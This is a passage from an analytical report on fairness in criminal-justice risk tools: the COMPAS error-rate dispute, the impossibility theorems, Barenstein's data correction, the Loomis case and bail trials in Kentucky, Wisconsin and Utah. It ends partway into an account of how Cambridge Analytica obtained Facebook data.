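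A county could equalise the false positive rates, but this would create a disparity elsewhere. If high scores remained correct 59.1 per cent of the time in both groups, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level would mean missing about 68 per cent of Black reoffenders, up from 28. Alternatively, the county could give up predictive parity and equalise both error rates. If Black defendants had the white error rates, high scores would be correct 70 per cent of the time for Black defendants but only 59 per cent of the time for white defendants. Chouldechova thinks this second option may be preferable in some cases, and notes that the county could achieve it by using a different cutoff for each group. Two people with the same score could then get different labels because of their race.

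Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, with no cutoff. They treat each score as a probability and set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group with a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
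- **Balance for the positive class.** People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a tool can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. To see why, let *x* be the average score of non-reoffenders and *y* that of reoffenders. The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. Calibration requires the average score of a whole group to equal its base rate, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to

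$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

Two groups with different values of *p* can satisfy this with the same *x* and *y* only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0. Every reoffender then has a score of 100 per cent and everyone else has zero, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the fairness conditions cannot all hold, even approximately, unless the groups' base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. These limits apply however the scores are produced, so a panel of judges estimating probabilities from the case files would face them just as a computer program does.

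The theorem applies to whatever outcome the data record, which here is arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. If the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, the base rates of actual offending, which neither side in the dispute could measure, might be closer together or further apart than the recorded 51 and 39 per cent.

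### A mistake in the follow-up window

After ProPublica published its data, researchers spent three years testing new definitions of fairness on the files, apparently without anyone noticing a flaw in how the reporters had built them. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the flaw by plotting the dates on which defendants were scored. The records stopped on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. The reporters had correctly removed defendants scored after that date who had not reoffended, but had kept those who had. As a result, the two-year file contained 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded.

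Removing them leaves 6,216 people and changes some of the figures considerably.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| High scores that proved correct | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Low scores that proved correct | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

ProPublica's central finding holds despite the mistake. The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the mistake affected none of them. The false negative rates hardly change, because the 998 extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the other reoffenders.

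The correction weakens Northpointe's side of the argument more. Barenstein points out that both the company and Flores and colleagues used the same faulty files without noticing the problem. In the corrected data, nearly half of all high scores are wrong, and the gap in predictive parity grows from four percentage points to six. The base rates are also further apart in the sense that matters for Chouldechova's formula. If the other two measures were equal, the Black false positive rate would have to be 73 per cent higher than the white one, up from 63 per cent in the original data.

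### Age, secrecy and the effect of race

ProPublica's second claim, that race is associated with a higher score even when other factors are equal, is much harder to test while the formula is secret. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to get around this by estimating the effect of age. A first-time arrestee with no other risk factors should have the lowest possible score for his age, so these people should form the bottom edge of a plot of everyone's raw score against age. Under the weighted sum in Northpointe's guide, that edge would be a straight line. In the Broward data, it bends at about 33 and again at about 50. Each extra year lowers the general score by roughly 0.056 points before the first bend and by only 0.021 after the second.

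Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the estimated effect of age from the scores. The remainder did not seem to depend strongly on race, or even on criminal history. They also found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. A tool can therefore be unfair by that measure without any information about race or neighbourhood, if the defendants in one group are younger on average.

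They say ProPublica's model was invalid because it assumed a straight-line effect of age, but the model in ProPublica's article sorted defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45). The bands are wide, though, and if Black defendants were typically younger within each band, the model would have mistaken part of the effect of age for an effect of race. The objection applies more directly to Chouldechova's adjusted analysis, which did treat the effect of age as a straight line. She estimated that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were 1.72 times higher for Black defendants after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the current charge.

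However, their result doesn't rule out racial bias in COMPAS. They lacked the answers to the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and the 10 on substance abuse, so they could not check whether those answers carry information about race. Their firmer conclusion is about secrecy. They found many defendants with long criminal records and low scores, and could not tell whether the cause was a typing error, a gap in the records or the formula itself. They argue that a public model makes fairness easier to debate, whichever definition people prefer. They also cite several studies in which simple published formulas, based on age and past crimes, predicted as well as complicated ones.

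Researchers still disagree about the effect of race on COMPAS scores. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies three methods of causal inference to the COMPAS data. With each method, it finds that Black people's scores are 12 to 19 per cent higher than other people's, holding criminal history, socio-economic status and location constant. This supports ProPublica's second claim, which Rudin and colleagues dispute. But causal methods can adjust only for what the data contain, so they cannot adjust for the missing questionnaire answers. If those answers account for the gap, people will disagree about whether to call it racial bias or a legitimate difference in risk, as they did over OxRec's neighbourhood score.

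*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) uses the Broward files to examine whether Black and white defendants in the same risk band are rearrested after different lengths of time. A difference would point to influences outside the tool, such as policing or the conditions people return to. ProPublica's model had already shown some sign of a difference, since its published coefficient implies that Black defendants in the low band reoffended at a rate about 32 per cent higher than white defendants in that band. If anything, the score therefore understated the chance that a Black defendant in the low band would be arrested again.

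Hispanic defendants have received less attention. Chouldechova and Flores et al. both excluded defendants who were neither Black nor white. In ProPublica's model, Hispanic defendants were less likely than comparable white defendants to get a high score, but other research on pretrial scores reports evidence of a disparate impact on Hispanic defendants. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* finds the COMPAS data less informative about Black and Hispanic people than about others, which would make predictions for both groups less reliable.

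### How well anyone can predict reoffending

By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS classified 65 per cent of defendants correctly. In January 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in *Science Advances* that people with no legal training did about as well. Their finding weakens the argument that the tool's unequal errors are acceptable because it predicts much better than the alternatives.

equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* complained of serious errors. The company said that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of the questions play no part in the risk score. It also said that they had not tested their results on an independent sample. The first complaint is fair, but it doesn't affect the comparison, because the accuracy of a score doesn't depend on how many questions went into it.

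Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly identical results under similar conditions. On three other datasets, the algorithms were more accurate than people every time. The gap was particularly wide when participants were not told after each answer whether they were right. Judges seldom get such feedback, so the original experiment probably overstated how accurate human judgement is in practice. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more information about each defendant.

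Barenstein's correction makes the 65 per cent look less impressive. In the corrected data, COMPAS classifies 66 per cent of defendants correctly, compared with 64 per cent for labelling everyone low risk. Labelling everyone low risk would miss every reoffender, so accuracy alone is a poor way to judge a risk tool. Still, the narrow margin should make people cautious about claims that one method predicts better than another on the Broward files.

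Some researchers think the COMPAS data should not be used to test fairness methods at all. In 2021 Bao and colleagues objected that computer scientists were comparing methods on the data without regard to how criminal justice works. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists their concerns, which include possible errors in the records of race as well as the familiar problems with using arrests to measure crime and criminal history as an input. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) relays the advice not to demonstrate new methods on COMPAS, because misleading results could enter the public debate. *Beyond Incompatibility* accepts the criticism but still reports an experiment on the data, as a technical comparison with earlier work. This use is understandable, but it helps explain why one Florida county's records from 2013 and 2014 are still the usual example.

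The company has not changed its position. The undated equivant page *Risk/Needs Assessments* lists racial bias among the "myths" about such tools, and in 2024 the company published a further rebuttal of what it regards as misconceptions about COMPAS.

### Which measure should be equal

The counts are no longer in serious dispute. ProPublica's critics reproduced the gap in error rates, the gap remained after Barenstein's correction, and the theorems follow from the definitions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right, each by its own measure. Both were right about the arithmetic, but a court still has to decide which measure should matter, and further analysis of the Broward data cannot settle that.

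The case for equal error rates rests on how the scores treat people who will not reoffend. Among them, a Black defendant has a 45 per cent chance of a high score, compared with 23 per cent for a white defendant. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the objection similarly, saying that non-reoffenders in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant their higher scores.

Chouldechova illustrates how unequal error rates could affect sentences with a deliberately crude rule under which everyone with a high score gets the maximum sentence and everyone else gets the minimum. Black non-reoffenders would then serve longer on average than white non-reoffenders, by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the two sentences are a year apart, this is about two and a half months using ProPublica's figures. Black reoffenders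 would also serve over two months more on average than white reoffenders, because a smaller share of them get low scores. She found that the difference in false positive rates persisted among defendants with few or no prior offences.

The argument for calibration is that it lets a judge treat everyone with the same score alike. If a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one race than for the other, a judge who knew this would have a reason to consider race when interpreting it.

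Error rates are also an awkward measure of fairness because they depend on who else is in the group. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people who will not reoffend have high scores. The police then arrest another 1,000 harmless people from the same community for trivial offences, and all of them get low scores. The false positive rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent. By that measure the tool has become much fairer to the community, even though the original 400 are no better off and 1,000 more people have been arrested.

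Calibration alone isn't enough to make a tool fair either. A tool that gave every defendant in a neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average risk could be perfectly calibrated while ignoring all differences among its residents. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. That would remove the main reason to treat calibration as the only standard.

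*Reevaluating COMPAS* also discusses the philosopher Benjamin Eva's proposal that a fair tool must at least satisfy "base rate tracking", which means roughly that the difference between two groups' average scores should match the difference between their base rates. In ProPublica's data, 59 per cent of Black and 35 per cent of white defendants had high scores, a gap of 24 points, while the base rates were only 12 points apart. The comparison is rough because a cutoff can exaggerate a modest difference in average scores, but it shows a disparity that predictive parity would not reveal. A simpler standard, statistical parity, would require the same share of each group to have high scores whatever the base rates. Chouldechova finds this standard hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

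The tool also falls short of Northpointe's own standard, predictive parity, when men and women are compared. ProPublica estimated that 61 per cent of men in the highest band reoffended within two years, but only 48 per cent of women. A judge who read the label the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe offers a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use. Few people on either side of the dispute paid much attention to the gap between men and women, though it is a clearer failure of predictive parity than any in the figures on race.

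The choice also depends on how the score is used. When a high score means detention or a longer sentence, a false positive deprives the defendant of freedom, and unequal false positive rates are a serious wrong. Some agencies use scores to decide who gets help staying out of trouble. Chouldechova notes that a high score may then be a benefit, in which case the people wronged most are those incorrectly rated as low risk. In Broward, the tool made that error for a larger share of white reoffenders than Black ones.

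## What courts and officials do with the scores

The harm a biased score does depends on how closely judges, parole boards and probation officers follow it, and on what the law lets them use it to decide.

### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless mentioned the "risk assessment tools", the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation. The two sentences totaled six years of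 confinement and five of supervision.

Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Northpointe kept the formula secret, so he couldn't check the score's accuracy. The score also described a group rather than him, and it took his gender into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), all seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him.

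On secrecy, the court pointed out that the COMPAS report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as how often the police had arrested Loomis, and that he could have corrected any wrong answers. He and the judge also had the same report. This answers the complaint that the judge knew something Loomis did not, but only because neither of them knew how the answers were weighted. Without the weights, a defendant may find a mistake in the answers and still be unable to show that it affected the score.

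A New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez in 2016 despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, and his high COMPAS score counted against him. Rodríguez said the form contained a wrong answer to a question about whether he had notable disciplinary issues. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler, who publicised the case in 2017, wrote that he could not explain the error's effect without knowing how COMPAS weighted the answers, or persuade anyone to correct it. He went back to the board with the same score and won parole in 2017. His case shows that the right to check the answers can be of little use in practice, though nobody outside the company that makes COMPAS can say how much the disputed answer raised his score, or whether the board would have released him earlier without it.

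The Wisconsin court also didn't know how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men, and neither could prove it because the formula was secret. The court decided the dispute didn't matter, because men and women reoffend at different rates and a tool that ignored this would give inaccurate scores for both.

The court did restrict the use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now carry these limits and five warnings:

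- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation for Wisconsin. Agencies need to keep checking and updating such tools as populations change.
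- The developers intended COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply consistently. The court lets judges use a low score to divert an offender from prison, but forbids them to use a score to decide whether to imprison someone. An offender denied diversion because of a high score is in nearly the same position as one imprisoned because of it.

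The court also accepted the sentencing judge's later statement that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. That may well be true, but people often don't know what influenced them, and an appeal court can't rerun the hearing to check. Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it, a distinction that also requires judges to know how the score influenced them. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also objected that the court, which "needed all the help it could get," had refused a brief from Northpointe when neither side's lawyers could explain how COMPAS worked.

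The US Supreme Court asked the federal government for its opinion on the case in March 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, and declined to hear it later that year. A law-review note, *Algorithmic Injustice*, argues that the Wisconsin court failed to protect defendants' rights. The ruling contains no evidence on whether the court's warnings changed any sentences.

### Sentencing in Virginia

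In a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) wrote that the effects of risk tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". They then studied Virginia in detail. The state had added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, a low score produced a recommendation against jail or prison, and for sex offenders, a high score raised the upper end of the recommended sentence, but judges could ignore both.

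Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether judges responded to the scores by comparing people just on either side of a cutoff. People one point below the cutoff are much like those one point above it, so a sudden difference in their sentences probably comes from the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and their sentences were 34 per cent longer. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders whom the guidelines recommended for diversion.

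The economists then compared offenders who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the reform. Among nonviolent offenders, neither the chance of incarceration nor the average sentence changed. Judges had shifted punishment from people with low scores to people with high ones. That shift should have reduced crime if judges learned something new from the scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that crime fell. Over time, judges seemed to use the scores less.

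Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Relative to older defendants, the reform raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and their sentences by 12 per cent. In simulations where every judge followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53 per cent. Judges who spared a 19-year-old with a high score may have done so because they thought a teenager deserves less punishment, a value judgment that risk scores don't cover, and not because they predicted badly.

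Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps in sentencing across the state, although their estimates can't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. The gaps did widen in the courts that responded most to the scores, both because Black defendants had higher scores on average and because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. This difference in leniency would remain even if the tool were fair by every measure in the COMPAS dispute.

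The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), keeps the main conclusion that the tool did not reduce incarceration or detectably improve public safety.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Virginia's tool for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, but sex offenders' sentences became shorter on average after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave judges political cover. Judges face more criticism for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for locking up someone harmless, and a low score lets them share the blame.

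Kentucky provides a better test of this idea. Bail judges there could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Because the method of calculating risk stayed the same, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

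After the change, decisions not to set money bail rose by 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk cases, relative to high-risk ones. Part of this rise occurred because the policy also required judges to look at the risk levels, which Albright estimates they had already been using in about 80 per cent of cases. After accounting for the other 20 per cent, Albright finds that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a risk score.

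These findings fit the theory that a recommendation protects judges from blame, though Albright infers the motive from the judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* has related evidence from judicial elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual rate shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little.

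Kentucky's reform was not a lasting success. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after risk assessments became mandatory, but says such tools have generally achieved little, partly because judges appear to ignore them. According to research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Kentucky tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. This can happen even when more people are released overall, if one group benefits more than another.

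### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight or nine facts about charges and criminal history, but not race or gender. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of new crime from 1 to 6, and gives a warning flag for violence. Separate local rules turn these into a recommendation. Court staff gave the PSA printout to the judicial officer if the case number ended in an even digit and withheld it otherwise. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two more years of follow-up.

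*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary for the county by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), gives the final results. The printouts moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45 per cent were released without having to pay when the officer had the printout, compared with 58 per cent when the officer did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But 28 per cent of defendants in the PSA group and 27 per cent in the other group were arrested for a new offence, a difference that could be due to chance. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

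Judging whether the printouts made decisions more accurate is harder, because nobody can observe what a defendant who had to pay bail would have done without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use the randomisation to get around this. Let *h* be the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble if released without bail, and *r* the share who are in fact released that way and stay out of trouble. Then *h* − *r* is the share who get bail unnecessarily. Nobody knows *h*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups apart from chance, so it cancels out of the comparison:

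$$(h-r_1)-(h-r_0)=r_0-r_1$$

Here $r_1$ is the share with the printout and $r_0$ the share without. In an invented example, if $r_0$ were 60 per cent and $r_1$ were 57 per cent, the printouts would have caused three more unnecessary bail decisions per 100 defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to interim data on 1,891 first arrests and found that the PSA did not significantly improve accuracy. Following its recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who didn't need it.

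They report that the judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases. According to the counts in an earlier version, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), that is the rate when the judge had not seen the recommendation. When the judge had seen it, the rate was 24 per cent (232 of 948 cases). About a quarter of defendants in each group got cash bail, so the printouts mainly changed which defendants got it.

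A second trial, in four Utah counties, had a very different pattern of disagreement. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests. Judges made the first decision from the paperwork, without a hearing or any argument from a lawyer. The following shares, calculated from the published counts and percentages, cover only cases in which the judge received the PSA.

| | Dane County | Utah |
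|---|---|---|
| Judge departed from the recommendation | 24% | 52% |
| Tool recommended release without bail, judge set bail | 11% | 72% |
| Tool recommended bail, judge released without it | 48% | 16% |

Most departures were lenient in Dane County and harsh in Utah. The PSA still seems to have influenced some judges in Utah, where 24 per cent of defendants were released without cash bail when judges had the PSA and 18 per cent when they did not. Wisconsin's corrections department had expected its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases. That is much lower than the rate in either trial, though the decisions and tools were different.

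Frequent overrides improve decisions only if officials have useful information that the tool lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. This finding is less favourable to judges than the Dane County result, so whether officials should defer to a tool probably depends on the tool and the official.

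Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons for the lack of effect in Dane County: the PSA separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly, and bail itself seemed to make little difference. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but behave if they had to pay a small amount. For everyone else, choosing between those two options could not have prevented misconduct, even with perfect predictions.

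In the trial, the same officials saw the PSA in some cases and not in others, so what they learned from the printouts could have affected their decisions in the cases without them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to examine how such features of a trial can distort its estimates.

### Who can manipulate a score

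People can change a score's effect openly, by overriding it, or less visibly, by changing its inputs. Researchers can count overrides, so there is strong evidence that they happen, but the evidence for manipulated inputs is much weaker.

The item that Rodríguez disputed requires an assessor to decide which disciplinary issues are notable, which leaves some room to slant the answer. The criminologist Kelly Hannah-Moffat and two colleagues called this sort of process "negotiated risk" in a 2009 article on probation in Canada. Officers there kept exercising discretion through the tools that were supposed to limit it. Interviews can establish that this happens but not how often. The Wisconsin court also cites a 2007 review for California's prisons, which found no sound evidence that different assessors would rate the same person consistently on COMPAS. A later California study described the tool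 as reliable, and inconsistent ratings could reflect honest disagreement. Nothing in Rodríguez's case establishes that anyone deliberately slanted the disputed answer.

Police and prosecutors affect scores without filling in the form. The PSA counts the current charge and past convictions, so a prosecutor who charges a scuffle as a violent offence may raise the defendant's score, and a plea bargain may lower the score in a later case. These effects follow from how the tool works. The trials did not examine whether prosecutors choose charges with the score in mind.

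Loomis and Rodríguez needed openness, but publishing the weights would also show defendants which answers help most. This problem is mostly confined to tools that rely on interviews. The PSA uses records, and a defendant cannot change a previous conviction through his answers. A public formula based on records would let him check the score without giving him much chance to manipulate it.

Judges can also use scores selectively. The Verge's *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want* reports on interviews by Sino Esthappan, a graduate student at Northwestern University. The headline suggests that a judge may cite a score that supports a decision and ignore one that doesn't. Selective use would not change the tool's error rates, but it would make the tool's influence on sentences very hard to trace.

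### The same formula under different rules

The PSA computes its scores in the same way everywhere. When Dane County officials, who held hearings, departed from its recommendations, they were mostly more lenient, while Utah judges, who read files, were mostly harsher. The two places differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a hearing. Kentucky offers firmer evidence that the rules around a score matter, because a recommendation changed bail decisions there while the calculation stayed the same.

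The choice of what to predict is just as important. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score estimates what will happen if the judge does nothing, but a judge also needs to know what bail would change. They propose a "triage score" that would consider both outcomes and how harmful the community considers each, including the harm of detaining someone who would have behaved well. They have not built a working tool, and the outcome under bail is difficult to estimate, but the proposal makes explicit a value judgement that is implicit in a risk score cutoff.

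Designers who examined only the formula would therefore miss much of what determines its effect on defendants, including who sees the score, what advice comes with it, whether a defendant can correct it, and what happens to an official who disagrees with it. Legislatures, courts and counties control most of these things, rather than the software company, and can change them long after the software is finished, as Kentucky did in 2011.

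## Harvested profiles and targeted political advertising

Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy in the British SCL Group, is the best-documented case behind the charge that social networks can be manipulated. In 2014 and 2015 it bought personality scores and other data on about 30 million American Facebook users from an academic, to aim political advertisements at particular kinds of people. Investigators have worked out in detail how the data left Facebook, but the evidence on whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote is much weaker.

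Most of the detail comes from regulators, and its legal standing varies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Cambridge Analytica of deceiving Facebook users. Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* explains that the company, by then bankrupt, never replied, so the commission took the facts in the complaint as true. The complaints against Facebook by the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are allegations, and Facebook settled them. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), searched Cambridge Analytica's offices and seized its computers. Facebook eventually paid the ICO's £500,000 fine without admitting liability, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Imposes Maximum Fine on Facebook for Compromising User Data*. The lack of a contested trial matters less because the agencies agree on the main steps.

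### How the data left Facebook

Psychologists at the University of Cambridge had found that the pages people "like" on Facebook help predict their personality. Cambridge Analytica wanted to use this finding in American campaigns, so it needed to know which pages millions of voters had liked. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2019), the first version of Facebook's Graph API, an interface for outside developers, could supply this information because anyone who authorised an app also gave its developer data about their friends. Facebook announced in April 2014 that a new version would end access to friends' data. New apps lost access at once, but existing ones kept it for a year, so Cambridge Analytica needed a partner who already had an app.

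It first approached David Stillwell, whose personality quiz had collected a large set of Facebook data for research. Stillwell refused on data protection grounds, according to the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018). Another Cambridge psychologist, Aleksandr Kogan, agreed. He had built an app for his own studies in November 2013. He set up a company, Global Science Research, on 29 May 2014, and six days later it signed a contract with Cambridge Analytica's affiliate SCL Elections. Earlier in May he had asked Facebook for wider access that would continue after the year was up. Facebook refused because the request broke its terms, but it left his existing access in place, according to the ICO's letter closing its investigation (2020).

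That summer the survey company Qualtrics paid Americans a few dollars at most to take a personality test and log in to the app. Half of them at first refused to give the app access to their Facebook data, so Kogan and Cambridge Analytica added a promise that it would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But the app did download each person's Facebook user ID, which links directly to their profile. It also downloaded the names, birth dates, cities and likes of their friends, who had not taken the test.

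The original contract covered voters in 11 states. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2019), Kogan had delivered data on people in all 50 states by the end of May 2015 under a further contract worth £200,000. *The Guardian* revealed the arrangement in December 2015. Within days, Kogan and Cambridge Analytica confirmed to Facebook that he had passed on personality scores, but he admitted only six months later that he had also sold the underlying data. More than 30 Facebook employees learned of the breach, but until March 2018 the company told investors only that user data might be misused.

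The press at first put the number of people affected at about 50 million. On 4 April 2018 Facebook raised it to as many as 87 million, as Segarra (2018), in *Facebook Says Millions More Users Were Affected by the Cambridge Analytica Scandal*, reported. The published figures differ mainly because they count different things:

- **People who used the app.** The FTC gives 250,000 to 270,000 in the United States, and the ICO up to about 320,000 in all.
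- **Friends whose data the app collected.** The FTC gives 50 to 65 million.
- **Everyone whose data the app might have collected.** This is Facebook's 87 million, about 70.5 million of them in the United States. Facebook called it a maximum and admitted that it did not know exactly how many people the leak had affected, according to TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*.
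- **People whose data reached Cambridge Analytica.** The SEC gives about 30 million, all in the United States.

By the FTC's figures, each person who took the test exposed roughly 185 to 260 others. Only 1,040 people in Britain used the app, by one of Facebook's counts, but it collected data on at least a million British users, many of them presumably friends of app users abroad. The 87 million figure shows how much data the interface could expose, but the 30 million figure matters more for the elections because Cambridge Analytica had those people's data.

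### What Facebook's design allowed

By default, Facebook shared people's data with the apps their friends used. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), the setting to stop this was on a page about applications, separate from the privacy page, so people who used no apps had no reason to look there. Friends' apps could collect even posts restricted to "Friends". Developers could get 30 kinds of information about an app user's friends, including their religion, political views and relationships.

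Facebook had known about this problem for years. The FTC had accused it of deceiving users over the same practice, and the two sides settled in 2012. Facebook put a warning on its privacy page around that time, then removed it about four months after the settlement took effect.

The checks on developers were weak too. Developers only had to tick a box agreeing to Facebook's rules, which forbade selling user data. Software confirmed that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not review the policy. This check was unlikely to catch Kogan and Cambridge Analytica when they rewrote the terms of a research app for commercial use. The Department of Justice also alleges that when Facebook did discover violations, it considered how much money the developer brought in.

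Once a developer had copied the data, Facebook could not get it back. It had no organised system for tracking what developers took, so it could not tell where most of the data had gone. Fortune (2018) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, conceded in April 2018 that the company would not be able to find "every single bad use of data". Facebook relied on written assurances that Kogan's data had been deleted, and Cambridge Analytica did not sign its certificate of deletion until April 2017, 16 months after the story in *The Guardian*. The ICO later learned that Cambridge Analytica's staff had been unsure whether the deletion had worked. It also found data that appeared to be Kogan's in personal Gmail accounts, and evidence that he had shared some with other organisations, including the University of Toronto. According to DataIQ's *ICO confirms maximum £500,000 fine for Facebook*,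 the ICO criticised Facebook for doing too little to secure deletion and for not suspending SCL until 2018.

This fits Spiekermann's diagnosis fairly well. The interface released the data, and the app requested permission through the Facebook login, which may be what Spiekermann means by blaming the way platforms authenticated users. KQED's *Facebook Says Cambridge Analytica Data Grab May Be Much Bigger* quotes Zuckerberg admitting that Facebook had not thought enough about how people could use its tools to do harm. That sounds like the lack of foresight that VBE should cure, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Facebook had kept sharing friends' data after a regulator objected to how it did so.

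### From likes to personality scores

The scientific basis for the project was a 2013 paper by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, who studied the likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers. They condensed the record of who liked which pages into 100 broad patterns of taste, then used regression to predict people's traits from those patterns. Given a random Democrat and a random Republican, the model could tell which was which 85 per cent of the time. Personality was harder to predict. The correlation between prediction and test result was between 0.29 and 0.43 for the five traits psychologists usually measure: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

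A correlation of that size leaves a lot of room for error. If both scores follow a normal distribution and *r* is the correlation between them, the chance that somebody with an above-average predicted score also has an above-average test score is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

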